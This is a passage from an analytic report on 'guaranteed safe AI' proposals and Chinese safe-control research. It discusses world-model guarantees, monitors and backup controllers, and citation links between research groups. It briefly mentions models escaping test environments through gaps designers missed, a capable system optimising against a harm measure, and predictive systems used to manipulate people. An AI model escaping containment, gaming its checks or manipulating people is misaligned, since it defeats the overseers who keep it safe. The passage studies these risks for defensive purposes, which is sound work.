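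Bajcsy and Fisac list four sources for the constraint: rules written by designers, the model's common sense, direct feedback from people, and needs that the model infers from a person's behaviour. Their examples of direct feedback include the harmfulness labels of Safe RLHF. Their scheme therefore already includes Chinese research on language models, as a way to learn the constraint rather than to enforce it.

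### Objections and replies

The proponents themselves discuss the main objections, one of which is that specifications are always incomplete. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Defining harm by its consequences would require a very detailed model of the world. Forbidding advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. A simpler measure might work until a capable system optimises against it, after which the measure can stop reflecting real harm.

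They reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do, and that AI could help to draft and criticise specifications. They also suggest specifying the behaviour of a whole system when its parts are hard to define. For example, engineers can require that a car not hit a pedestrian even though nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. This works well for cars because engineers can define a collision as a physical event, without mentioning the camera. It helps much less with deception, which is as hard to define for a whole system as for one part.

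A second objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a guarantee can include the model's uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy that is safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, this gives 90 per cent for 100 steps but only 37 per cent for 1,000. The reply is mathematically sound, but a long guarantee requires a very accurate model. Someone also has to justify the value of ε, which is difficult if the AI system itself creates situations nobody has seen before.

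They also argue that accurate models must be possible, because an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need an accurate understanding of the world. But that understanding might exist only inside a neural network, and a verifier needs a model that people can inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy and interpretability may conflict, especially in models of human behaviour. They propose specifying a set of things people might do and proving safety for all of them. As in the popcorn example, the system has no safe action if the set is too large, and the set may exclude what the person actually does if it is too small.

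Their most general reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage over testing, because regulators and other outsiders can challenge explicit assumptions. But the reply does not show that anyone can build a good enough model for a chatbot.

Even a correct proof covers only the model. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical hardware weaknesses that the proofs did not cover. They propose verifying the hardware too, and monitoring the system for signs that the world model is wrong. If any appear, a simpler backup controller would take over, since switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous. They also suggest approving a system for a limited period, so that the proof has to cover less time.

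These measures work best when a problem develops slowly enough for the backup to act. For example, a monitor may detect in time that a car's brakes grip less than expected. But in the incidents that TC260 describes, models escaped from test environments through gaps the designers had missed. In such cases, the escape may be the first sign that the world model is wrong.

Bajcsy and Fisac are more cautious about guarantees. Because their approach relies on learned components, they expect only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, which leave room for very rare disasters. They also warn that if a system can predict how people respond over long conversations, someone could use it to manipulate them.

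### Who cites whom

The reference lists of the two alignment-related proposals show little contact with the Chinese control groups. Dalrymple and colleagues cite more than 200 works, and Bajcsy and Fisac cite more than 110. Only two of these works come from the Chinese groups covered in the earlier sections, both from Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University. Dalrymple and colleagues cite the group's alignment survey as evidence that extensive research has not solved the problem, and Bajcsy and Fisac cite Safe RLHF. Neither list includes the Tsinghua reachability papers, although the work by Yu and colleagues had appeared two years earlier.

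Western control researchers know the Tsinghua work. The survey of HJ reachability by Ganai and colleagues at the University of California San Diego compares 14 main works in a table, including the paper by Yu and colleagues. Its system has 112 state variables, the most of any work in the table that does not use camera images. Fisac is first author of three other works in the table, so anyone reading the survey for Fisac's research would also find Tsinghua's.

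The Chinese groups draw heavily on Western control theory and much less on Western alignment research. The Tsinghua vehicle group learned from Fisac's method and adapted puzzles from DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds*. The AEGIS paper, which describes a safety filter for robot arms, cites nothing on language-model alignment. The Peking group is the exception because it works on both control theory and alignment.

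Joint papers and citations put the Tsinghua group within two or three steps of both Western proposals, but these links do not show that anyone passed on an idea. Yang and colleagues wrote their feasibility tutorial with Masayoshi Tomizuka of the University of California, Berkeley, and Changliu Liu of Carnegie Mellon University. Both hold engineering posts, Tomizuka in a mechanical engineering department and Liu in a robotics institute. Bajcsy also works at Carnegie Mellon, and she and Fisac cite a reachability paper that Tomizuka co-wrote. Milan Ganai co-wrote the survey that includes Tsinghua's method, as well as the spacecraft paper with Barrett, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper.

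Researchers who change universities are another possible link. Haitong Ma, second author of the paper by Yu and colleagues, moved from Tsinghua to Harvard. A researcher who moves can bring a method to the new university, but is not working on alignment unless their research changes too.

Institutional contact is easier to find. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, now in its second edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Its 24 senior advisers include Russell, along with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI is in the writing group and co-wrote the Peking survey of alignment. The report thus connects Chinese institutions to Bengio and Russell, two leading proponents of guaranteed safe AI. But none of the three people from China is known for work on controllers, and advising on a broad report is a weaker tie than writing a technical paper together.

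This sample is small and favours well-known work. The three Western papers whose citations are compared here are all from 2024, so the comparison cannot show whether contact has increased since then.

### Why the links are missing

Language explains little of the gap, because the Tsinghua, Peking and verification groups publish their main papers in English and Western control researchers use them. Language may matter more for the Chinese-language surveys of safe RL and ADP, which few foreign researchers could read without translation.

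Publication venue explains the lack of citations better for ADP researchers than for Yu and colleagues. ADP researchers publish mainly in control and neural-network journals, which alignment researchers have little reason to follow. Yu and colleagues presented their method at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, but the two Western proposals still did not cite it.

Citation and some joint work have continued despite political barriers. Ganai and colleagues included the Tsinghua method in a survey that the US Office of Naval Research helped to fund, and the tutorial with Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon appeared in January 2026. Politics could still discourage visits, shared grants or work on sensitive systems, and reference lists would not show this. Funding may also limit collaboration, because a British programme for mathematical safety and a Chinese grant for intelligent vehicles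 pay for related mathematics but bring together different people.

A stronger explanation is that the works address different problems. Both Chinese works that the Western proposals cite concern alignment or language models, while the uncited ones concern vehicles and other physical systems. Dalrymple and colleagues cover many subjects, so they mention control theory only briefly and cite mostly general works on it. They had no particular need to cite a paper on learning the feasible set of a small drone.

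This does not explain the omission by Bajcsy and Fisac, who discuss exactly the kind of method that Yu and colleagues developed. Their sentence on safety-critical reinforcement learning cites three papers, all co-written by Fisac. Researchers everywhere tend to cite the work they know best, and a position paper need not be complete. Bajcsy and Fisac do cite at least one piece of Chinese control research, a 2023 paper on CBFs co-written by Jiahu Qin of the University of Science and Technology of China.

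Personal contact may therefore matter as much as any formal barrier. Dalrymple and colleagues say the Bletchley summit was a key cause of their paper, because four people already well known in the field learned there how much their plans had in common. Yao and Zhang now advise on the same report as Russell, but comparing methods would fall to researchers like Fisac and Shengbo Eben Li, whose groups have worked on the same equation since at least 2022.
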